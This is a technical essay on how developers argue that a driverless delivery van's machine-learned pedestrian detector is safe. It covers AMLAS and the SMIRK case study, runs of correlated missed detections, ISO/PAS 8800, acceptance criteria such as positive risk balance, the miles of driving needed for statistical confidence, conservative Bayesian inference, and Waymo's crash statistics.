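UL 4600 requires the delivery van's developer to support its claims about perception, but it does not specify how to argue about a detector whose behaviour nobody wrote down. With ordinary software, engineers can trace each hazard through a safety requirement to particular lines of code and their tests. They can also use this trace to find code that no requirement calls for and that might do something dangerous, and to work out where to look when a test fails.

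No line of code in the van's detector specifies how to recognise a pedestrian, so the chain from hazard to implementation breaks there. Its developers started with examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an image and each y is the right answer, such as a box around a person. They assumed that some function f gives the right answer for every image, though nobody can write f down. Training adjusted the numbers inside another function, h, until h(x) was close to y for most of the examples. Engineers can therefore compare h with f only on labelled images. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as replacing a detailed specification with data.

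More testing cannot fully repair the chain. A single frame from a high-definition video camera contains over six million values, so testers cannot try every possible image. With ordinary code, one test input can often stand for many because the program treats them alike, but a learned detector may find a person in one frame and miss the same person in a nearly identical one. If the detector fails a test, its developers have no faulty line of code to correct. They usually add images and retrain it, which may also change answers that were previously right.

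### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for rebuilding the chain with other evidence. It divides the work into six stages and provides templates in Goal Structuring Notation. The method mainly suits components that learn from labelled examples before they go into service, as the van's detector did.

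In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) believe they were the first outsiders to apply the whole method. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, on a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for this tiny domain, the safety case was large, with 34 items of evidence.

The first stage defines the scope. The claim is that the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in its defined environment. The van's detector might have to report every pedestrian on or near the van's path from 40 metres away, in the correct position. The evidence describes the van, its surroundings and the detector's role. The weak point is the template's assumption that the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle have found the right requirements. If they forgot people lying in the road, the later stages may not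 include tests for them. SMIRK's requirements, for example, cover only upright pedestrians.

In the second stage, the developer translates the requirement into measurable performance targets for the model. For the van, these might be a maximum miss rate and a maximum position error of 50 centimetres, both of which must hold in every kind of light in the domain. The developer claims that the targets preserve the intent of the original requirement, and supports this with expert reviews and simulations of a van whose detector only just meets them.

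Combining several safety requirements into one score can easily hide a failure to meet one of them. In their worked example, Paterson and colleagues require a detector to find a stop sign in 95% of frames, and set limits on false alarms and position errors. They then combine these requirements into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. A detector that found only 92% of the signs, but placed them perfectly and never raised a false alarm, would score about 0.92 and pass, despite violating the 95% requirement. However, Paterson and colleagues expect the developer to justify the threshold against each requirement, and here that justification would fail.

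The claim in the third stage, which covers data, is that the images are sufficient for training and testing. They must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the van, that means images taken from the right camera height in all the district's weather and light, with correct marks and enough of them showing children. The evidence is a log of how the engineers collected and prepared the images, together with checks of the finished sets.

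Completeness is the hardest property to achieve, because the domain's conditions combine in too many ways to photograph them all. Some scenes are also too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a fast car. Developers can simulate these scenes, but then have to show that the simulation resembles a real street. The labels on the images can also be wrong. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical model whose errors fell by 30% when specialists resolved their disagreements about each image instead of taking a majority vote.

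In the fourth stage, model learning, the developers must support the claim that they chose and trained the model suitably. They log their decisions and test candidate models on images kept out of training. A model may still fit its training images too closely and do worse on others. Borg and colleagues set SMIRK's detection threshold to give a false detection in 0.1% of images during development. On the next set of images, the rate was 0.42%, because the detector mistook cones and spheres for people. Dividing the images carelessly can hide such a problem. If neighbouring frames of one video go into both the training and test sets, the van's developer is testing the detector on near copies of its training images.

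In the fifth stage, verification, other engineers test the chosen model on images its developers have never seen. The claim is that the model meets each requirement on these images. The testers should look for hard combinations, such as a partly hidden pedestrian in fog and low light. If the developers see the failures and train on those images, the test set no longer provides independent evidence.

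Engineers can also use mathematical proof, but the results are often hard to relate to conditions on a street. A proof that the detector's output stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06 does not show whether the detector will work in rain. Paterson and colleagues add that such methods could not yet handle networks as large as those in many industrial products.

The last stage is deployment, where the developer claims that the requirements still hold once the detector is in the van. The evidence comes from testing with the actual camera and computer, and from monitoring whether assumptions, such as the light level, hold in use. A small on-board computer may need a compressed model, which stores its numbers less precisely, and this weakens the argument because the earlier results came from the full version. An updated detector has to go through this stage again.

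The rest of the system also has to tolerate a learned component's errors. In an AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector is right in only 80% of frames, so the car uses the majority result from several consecutive frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. If errors always affected all five frames together, it would be right only 80% of the time.

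### Misses that come in runs

Suppose the van's developer improves the detector until it misses a pedestrian in only one frame in 1,000. If misses were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. But consecutive frames show the same child in the same dark coat against the same hedge, so one miss makes another more likely. If the chance of another miss after each miss is 50%, the probability of five in a row is 0.001 × 0.5⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵. That is about 60 billion times higher for the same single-frame miss rate.

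The effect on the van's argument depends on how late a report can come and still let the van stop in time. Claim C2, that the van does not drive into pedestrians more often than its share of the injury limit allows, assumes a report at 40 metres. The van needs 29.2 metres to react and stop from 50 km/h, which leaves a margin of 10.8 metres. At ten frames a second, each missed frame reduces that margin by 1.4 metres.

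| Misses in a row, starting at 40 metres | Distance lost | Probability if independent | Probability if each miss makes the next 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 m | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 6.9 m | 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 16,000) |
| 8 | 11.1 m | 10⁻²⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 128,000) |
| 12 | 16.7 m | 10⁻³⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ (1 in 2 million) |

The van still has room to stop after five misses in a row, but not after eight. Suppose each of the 40 vans approaches a pedestrian standing in its path ten times a day, or 146,000 times a year for the fleet. If misses were independent, the developer could ignore long runs, but with correlated misses a van would brake too late about once a year. About once in 14 years, a van would miss the pedestrian 12 times in a row and hit them at about 24 km/h unless they moved. The developer could therefore report an excellent miss rate for C3 and still be unable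 to support C2.

The 50% is illustrative, but misses do come in runs. SMIRK's detector missed pedestrians within 80 metres in 210 of 158,066 frames. If those misses had been independent, about three of the 152,395 overlapping five-frame sequences would have contained two or more misses. Borg and colleagues counted 201, even though they tested in a simulator with perfect weather. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) describes a real pedestrian whom a detector first found 2.5 seconds before a possible collision. At 50 km/h the van would cover about 35 metres in that time, so it would have stopped with less than 6 metres to spare.

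The length of a run of missed detections can matter more than the overall miss rate. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the duration of gaps in detection affected collisions much more than their frequency. Yet according to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), the standard model for tracking objects assumes that detections are independent from one moment to the next. Tracking software can bridge a short gap if the person has already been detected, but it cannot help with somebody the detector has never found.

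The developer should therefore replace C3 with a claim about runs, for example that the detector almost never misses a visible pedestrian for more than 0.7 seconds. Such a claim needs evidence from continuous recordings of many approaches, because separate images, like the 20,000 in the van's evidence, cannot support it. *The missing link* (2021) offers a template that connects the two levels with a "linking expression", a formula that gives an upper bound on the probability of a dangerous sequence from the error rates for single frames. The formula can differ between conditions, so the van's developer might need one for dry days and another for wet nights.

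### ISO/PAS 8800 and Defence Standard 00-055

AMLAS is only guidance, but for road vehicles the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour that results from an AI component's inadequate outputs, from mistakes in its development or from random hardware faults, and so applies the concerns of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components. If the van's detector missed a child in dark clothes, that would be an inadequate output, even though no part had broken.

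Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer sets safety requirements for the AI component, manages its data, tests it and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. This process closely resembles AMLAS, which Paterson and colleagues say has supported automotive industry guidance. Neither document sets a general limit on how often a detector may miss a pedestrian.

In British defence, the notes to Defence Standard 00-56 call for alternative arguments when nobody can trace a requirement into learned software. The companion standard, 00-055, covers "programmable elements", which include both software and programmable hardware. Contractors often work to civil standards instead, and the Ministry of Defence accepts this under 00-56 if the result is equivalent. Where the other standard falls short, the contractor has to derive further safety requirements. A conventional software standard would probably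 fall short for a learned detector, because such standards rely on tracing requirements into code.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, compare the assurance of AI-based autonomous systems with that of conventional safety-critical systems. They expect that combining extended methods "may go some way" to reducing the gaps between the two.

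### Asking less of the detector

A developer can also design the van so that its safety depends less on the learned part. If a simple radar brakes for any large object ahead, AMLAS allows a less demanding requirement for the camera's detector. Suppose the camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the radar one in 100. If either can trigger the brakes and their misses are independent, both miss one in 100,000. But heavy rain can impair both. If the radar misses 10% of the people the camera misses, both miss one in 10,000. The developer therefore has to test the two together, in the conditions most likely to impair both.

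SMIRK brakes only if the radar, the camera's detector and a monitor all agree, so any one of them can prevent braking. This suits a car with a driver, who can brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses but can hardly counteract sudden, needless braking. The van has no driver to correct a miss, so its developer could not copy this arrangement unchanged.

SMIRK's monitor is itself a learned component, which compresses each image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image differs from the training data, and SMIRK then rejects the detection. Within 80 metres, the monitor reduced false detections from 330 to 23, but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. About 92% of the extra misses involved one figure, a male construction worker. The training images contained only three figures, all adults in casual or business clothes, so the monitor had apparently learned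 to treat a man in work clothes as an anomaly.

Sequences of five frames with two or more misses rose to 2.3% of the total. Borg and colleagues' written requirement allowed 1%, but they compared the result with a limit of 3% and concluded that SMIRK had passed. In operation, SMIRK keeps rejecting any object that its monitor has rejected once, so one mistaken rejection could last for the whole approach. A monitor for the van should instead make it slow down for something unfamiliar.

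Rules that are not learned can limit what a learned system does. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that limits a driving model's throttle, brake and steering. Each limit follows from an established model of traffic safety or vehicle dynamics, so engineers can trace and check it like ordinary software. In tests on rare situations, the guard cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53% without retraining.

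However, the guard gets its information about the scene from the driving model. A rule that requires braking for a pedestrian has no effect if the model has not detected one. Such a guard is best at preventing bad decisions about things the model has detected. The developer could instead give the guard data from a separate sensor, but would then need evidence about that sensor's perception too.

### When there is no separate detector

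In end-to-end driving, one trained network turns sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking. According to *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026), recent models increasingly produce detections, tracks and maps as intermediate outputs. In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026) instead use perception modules only as teachers during training. This improved all six driving models they tested, none of which needs the modules on the road.

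If the van used an end-to-end network that also marked pedestrians, engineers could test the marks as before. But the results would support C2 only if the engineers also showed that the network uses the marks when it drives. Otherwise, the network might mark a child correctly and still plan a path that hits her.

Without any marks, claims C3 and C4 merge into one: when a pedestrian is in view 40 metres ahead, the network commands full braking in time. C5, about the brakes, is unaffected. Tests of whole approaches have the advantage of automatically including the effect of consecutive misses. But the 20,000 marked images no longer count as evidence, and a failed test doesn't show whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected her but didn't command braking.

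Researchers have offered several substitutes for the missing argument about a detector. Warwick and Wayve researchers outlined a safety case for AV2.0 based on the quality of the development process. *UniSTPA* (2025) extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis to data preparation, training and the network's internal layers. Applied to a motorway driving function, it revealed hazards such as badly designed scenes and biases in how the system combined sensor data. Such an analysis helps engineers decide what a safety case must cover, but it does not show that anyone has controlled the hazards.

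Others rely on measured driving performance. *DriveSafer* (2026) reports 48% fewer catastrophic failures on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, from adding safety guidance during training and driving. The method has yet to be tested on a real vehicle. *SafeDrive* (2026) criticises methods that score a whole path without modelling why it is safe, and puts reasoning about individual road users back into the network. That could give reviewers of a safety case something more specific to examine than a single score.

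Some driving systems learn by trial and error, guided by a reward, rather than from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to these systems, using a goods delivery vehicle as an example. The reward influences which situations the vehicle explores, and therefore which data it learns from, so the AMLAS stages for data and model learning may overlap. If a reward for quick deliveries led the vehicle to avoid busy streets during training, it would gain little experience of crowds.

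The most explicit safety argument is in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026). It covers SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language, then drives and explains what it is doing. The argument is that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and carries out safe ones in nine situations, such as overtaking and reversing.

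This addresses a hazard that a pedestrian detector does not have, since a passenger might tell the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. But SimLingo can recognise that instruction as dangerous only if it detects the person. The case therefore still depends on perception, which it covers with a single broad goal that SimLingo processes information from its camera properly. The case also applies only to driving in the CARLA simulator, so even if it succeeded completely, it would not show that SimLingo is safe on a real street.

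## How safe is safe enough, and what data can show it

Any argument about the delivery van's pedestrian detector ends with a rate of missed pedestrians, and somebody has to decide whether that rate is low enough. UL 4600 lets the developer choose the target. The developer then needs data that can show whether the van meets it, and if the target is a rate of deaths, that data takes a very long time to collect.

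### Four targets and one awkward fleet

Suppose that human drivers in a region would kill 100 people over a certain distance, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot, and that a driverless fleet would kill 50 over the same distance, 20 in vehicles and 30 on foot. The fleet would halve total deaths but kill more pedestrians. Four common acceptance criteria treat such a fleet differently.

| Criterion | What the developer must show | Does the fleet pass? |
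|---|---|---|
| ALARP | No further precaution is reasonably practicable | Not if an affordable precaution remains |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No remaining risk is one that society would find unacceptable | Only if pedestrians have no limit of their own |
| Positive risk balance | The fleet does less harm than average human drivers would | Yes |
| Careful and competent driver | The fleet is at least as safe as careful, competent human drivers | Probably not |

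The 50 lives saved do not count towards meeting ALARP. If better night cameras would prevent ten of the pedestrian deaths and cost £3 million, the operator has to fit them, because the benefit is about £10 million at HSE's benchmark of about £1 million per death. If no such measure existed, the fleet could meet ALARP even though it kills more pedestrians than human drivers do, as long as each pedestrian's own risk stayed tolerable.

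ISO 26262 uses the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk", and treats a risk as unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the circumstances. Someone has to turn this into numerical limits. A developer with a single limit for all deaths would accept a fleet that stayed within it even if many of those killed were pedestrians, while a developer with a separate limit for pedestrians could reject the same fleet.

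The phrase "positive risk balance" is associated with a German government ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that automated driving is justifiable only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. The idea is now part of international rules. According to Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, UN members agreed in 2026 on approval rules that require a driverless car to be at least as safe as a human driver.

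Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard, the safety of careful and competent human drivers. Such drivers would presumably kill fewer than 20 pedestrians over the same distance, so a fleet that kills 30 does worse on pedestrian deaths, though it might still match them on total deaths. The government's draft safety principles list the protection of vulnerable road users as a separate topic, which suggests that a low total would not be enough. The transport technology association ITS UK supports the draft, but argues in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) that the draft needs clear definitions and objective metrics. Without them, two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about this fleet.

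### The dispute over a single average

Koopman objects to using a positive risk balance as the only test. One reason is that a fleet can pass it while the benefits go to people in vehicles and the extra risk falls on pedestrians, who never agreed to the exchange. An average can also hide negligence. A court would not excuse a human driver who ran a red light and killed somebody just because the driver had a good record, and Koopman sees no reason to excuse a computer that did the same. He therefore proposes a definition of safety that relies on constraints.

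He also objects that the average includes drunk and reckless drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives the overall rate in the United States as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, with alcohol a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers covered almost none of those miles, the rate without their crashes would be about 0.64. This is a rough figure, since alcohol does not cause every crash in which it is a factor. A fleet with a rate of 0.8 would therefore be safer than the average driver but less safe than the average sober driver. Streetsblog (2026), an American news site about streets and transport, also considers the human record far too low a standard.

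The main reply is that delaying deployment also leads to deaths. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study which found that deploying vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. About 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, so a fleet that was 10% safer and drove a tenth of the miles would save roughly 370 lives a year. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the association, which represents state highway safety offices, complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record.

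This reply is strong against anyone who demands perfection, but it assumes that the fleet is slightly safer, which is very hard to establish in advance. Early deployment can also backfire. A fatal crash in Tempe helped end Uber's programme, and Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, stopped driverless operation in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. It seems reasonable to treat a positive risk balance as a minimum and to add limits on the risk to groups such as pedestrians. A fleet that saves lives overall but exceeds one of these limits would then have to improve before it expanded.

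### Miles without a death

The most direct way to show that a fleet meets a target is to drive it and count deaths. Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small. A fleet whose true rate is r or worse has at most this chance of a clean record. To reach a confidence level C, the developer has to drive until the chance is only 1 − C:

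e^(−rn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95% confidence, the fleet has to cover about three times the average distance between deaths, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The 40 delivery vans, each covering 100 km a day, would need about 300 years.

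The 95% means that a fleet no better than the benchmark would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. It is not the probability that the fleet is better, which also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand.

The rule also rejects good fleets. One that was five times safer than the benchmark would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. After one death, the developer needs a total of about 435 million miles for the same confidence, and after two about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock therefore asked two further questions, with these results:

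| Miles needed, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no worse than this, with no such event | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show that a fleet is 20% better than this (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

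Minor events provide useful data sooner because they are more common, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) pointed out in its analysis of 6.1 million miles of supervised driving. But a low rate of minor crashes does not guarantee a low rate of deaths, because a car that never has a minor crash could still, very rarely, fail to detect a pedestrian at full speed.

The human benchmark also changes. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, with 1.34 in 2022. A higher human death rate makes the developer's task easier by reducing the distance that must be driven without a death, which is only 224 million miles at the 2022 rate.

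Death counts could show a fleet's overall benefit long before they showed that it was killing more pedestrians. If the benchmark were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fifth of them pedestrians, Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that the fleet would need to drive about 1.1 billion miles to show that it had halved total deaths. It would need about 17 billion to show that pedestrian deaths had risen by half. An operator relying on death counts could expand the fleet for years before that rise became clear.

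### When the count starts again

The rate r applies only to one version of the system in one set of conditions. New software can change it, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires the test miles behind a reliability claim to come from the version the claim covers, with some road testing of each new version. If the vans received new software every fortnight, the fleet would drive 56,000 km, or about 35,000 miles, on each version. A fortnight without an injury would give less than 3% confidence that the version's injury rate is below the American rate of 77 per 100 million miles.

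Waymo pools all its driverless miles across software and hardware versions. It argues that researchers have long done the same for systems such as automatic emergency braking, and that splitting the data into smaller portions would reveal less. Pooling is a fair way to measure what a service has done so far, but it can hide a bad release. If one version were ten times as dangerous as the rest and drove 1% of the miles, the pooled rate would rise by only 9%. Waymo accepts that confidence in a new release is a separate question, which it answers by testing every candidate version against its acceptance criteria.

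The same problem arises in a new city. Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June 2026 without a crash that caused serious injury or death. Average human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet with the same crash rate would have a 15% chance of having none. Waymo does report statistically significant reductions in Atlanta for crashes causing any injury and crashes with airbag deployments, both of which are much more common.

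### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before a van drives its first public mile, its developer already has evidence from design analyses, track tests and simulations. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with road data. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that using knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes in this way could reduce the driving required.

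Ordinary Bayesian methods need a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. An assessor may be able to defend one or two statements about the rate but not a whole distribution. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that specifying a complete distribution often adds unjustified assumptions to what the assessor knows. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the statements the assessor can defend. It finds the lowest confidence that any prior distribution consistent with them would give.

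Suppose an assessor has a probability of θ that the van's death rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and wants to know whether it is below a required limit p, which is less strict. After n miles without a death, the least favourable distribution has only two points. It puts the probability θ exactly at ε, because that is the worst rate that meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because among the unacceptable rates that one is the most likely to produce a clean record. Bayes' rule then gives:

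Confidence = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Every other distribution consistent with the assessor's statement gives at least this much confidence. If p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of that, the number of miles needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on the starting belief.

| Initial confidence in the goal (θ) | Miles without a death needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
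| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who is 90% sure at the outset needs 76 million miles, compared with 275 million under the simple rule. One who is only 50% sure needs slightly more than 275 million, and one who is already 95% sure needs no driving at all. The safety case therefore has to justify θ, the assessor's initial confidence, with evidence, because an optimistic guess could replace hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

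Earlier versions of the method came from fields such as nuclear protection, where engineers expect no failures in testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to AI systems, which do fail in operation. Failures make the worst case much harsher. After a single death, the least favourable distribution could put the assessor's 90% on a rate of zero. The death has ruled that rate out, so the confidence would fall to zero. The assessor therefore also has to state the lowest credible rate. If that is 0.01 per 100 million miles, one death in the first 76 million miles would leave a confidence of about 16%. This is a guaranteed minimum, not a best estimate, but the developer could no longer claim 95%.

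### Reusing evidence after a change

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose giving partial weight to evidence gathered before a change, whereas developers often either keep or discard all of it. The paper's example is a vehicle that has driven through autumn and winter in one city and will now drive through spring and summer with the same software.

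The argument measures failures per scenario instead of per mile, with a required limit of 1 failure in 1,000 scenarios. It relies on two kinds of belief. The assessor is 80% sure that, in each season, the vehicle fails in no more than 1 scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

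After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the published confidence is 84.4% with no winter evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. By this estimate, 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter scenarios add less and less confidence, because they cannot show whether summer really is no worse than winter.

The confidence figures look too high for a worst case. A prior distribution can satisfy all the stated beliefs and give only 82.7% confidence without the winter evidence and 84.7% with it. The principle still holds, but a developer should recalculate the figures before using them in a safety case.

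The example also covers the easier case, in which the operator can be 90% sure that the new place is no worse than the old one. Operators usually expand into harder conditions, such as a wetter city, where nobody could claim that. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes for future work, so the method does not yet help with the van's fortnightly updates.

### The largest driverless fleet

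Waymo now has enough miles to test many of these claims. It reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company takes its crash data from reports it must file under federal rules, and compares them with police records of human drivers in the same areas. It counts every crash in which another vehicle or person touched its car, whoever was at fault, except when the car was parked.

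| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These differences imply about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, where average human drivers would have had 58. Because 3 is a small count, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.6 to 8.8. If the benchmark is exact, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. For crashes with any injury, the counts are about 183 and 1,024, and the interval for the reduction is 79% to 85%.

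The reduction varies a lot between types of crash. The next table gives some of the counts for crashes with any reported injury.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
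| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

On these figures, Waymo's fleet is not the awkward fleet, at least for injuries, because pedestrians benefit even more than the average road user.

Waymo did this analysis itself. Its methods come from peer-reviewed papers by its own staff, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The earlier papers also found reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that, at 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate was 80% lower for crashes with any reported injury and 55% lower for police-reported crashes. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a later paper, covering 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer pedestrian crashes.

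The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took 1,692 federal crash records from several companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024, and removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, which left 736 crashes. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases.

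Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (a ratio of 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40). The study also explains why rear-end crashes fell least in Waymo's own figures. Waymo's cars very rarely drove into the car in front (a ratio of 0.09), but other drivers still ran into them fairly often. That ratio was 0.60, and its interval of 0.35 to 1.03 just includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

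The study includes too few pedestrian and cyclist crashes to show much. The ratio for pedestrians is 0.24, with an interval from 0.03 to 1.69, based on one crash. The ratio for cyclists is 1.19, based on three crashes, and its interval, from 0.38 to 3.69, is compatible with a large reduction or a large increase. Waymo's later and larger data set suggests a reduction, but no outside group has yet checked it in the same way.

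IIHS has no stake in Waymo, but it had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures because federal rules do not require companies to publish such data. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS's president concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The results do not apply to other operators, and nobody can calculate comparable rates for them because they release few or no mileage figures.

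### How much depends on the benchmark

Comparisons with human drivers in San Francisco differ widely between analyses. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, its best result for any city. Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, their weakest result apart from Austin, where Waymo had two such crashes. Streetsblog suggests that inconsistent judgments about which crashes are reportable may explain part of this.

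The two human benchmarks differ far more than the two estimates for Waymo. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's benchmark includes a correction for unreported injury crashes, which it estimates at 32% of the total. This explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous, while IIHS uses the whole urban area. Waymo's choice is the fairer comparison for its own cars, but it depends on a model of how risk varies from street to street. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was still 76% lower than the IIHS benchmark.

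Several other features of the benchmark favour one side or the other:

- Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night.
- Many of its cars travel empty. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody in it, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that those crashes fell by a similar amount.
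- Human drivers have older cars on average. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which Waymo carried out with the insurer Swiss Re. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.
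- The average driver may be the wrong comparison for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco instead, but Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles there.

None of these benchmarks represents careful and competent drivers. Waymo has a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a driverless service "safe". Waymo agrees that its crash statistics do not establish that it is safe enough, and relies on its safety case for that claim.

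### Too few miles for deaths

Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's example, but the company says this is still too few to compare deaths. Their example used a national average fatality rate that included motorways. Teoh and colleagues count 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion human miles on comparable roads, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If Waymo had halved the rate, about three would be expected. A fleet no better than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so the data could not reliably show even a halving.

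A safety case also needs a rule for which deaths count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in August 2026 after a car in Dallas hit him and threw him into the opposite lane, where he struck a Waymo. Under a rule that counts every crash regardless of fault, this death belongs in Waymo's total, because police records would treat a human driver the same way. An engineer looking for software faults, however, might learn little from it. When only a handful of deaths are expected, counting or excluding one can change the result, so the developer should set the rule before looking at the data.

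### What simulation and track tests add

A developer cannot wait for deaths to accumulate, so it has to estimate the risk of rare events indirectly. One method is to multiply how often a dangerous situation occurs by how likely the vehicle is to crash in it. Developers can estimate the frequency from road data and the crash probability from simulation.

Suppose the delivery vans record five children running out between parked cars in a million kilometres. Engineers simulate 10,000 variations of this situation, with different speeds, distances and weather, and the van hits the child in 20 of them, or 0.2%. Combining the two rates gives an estimate of one collision per 100 million km, or one in 68 years for the fleet, which is too low for any affordable road test to measure.

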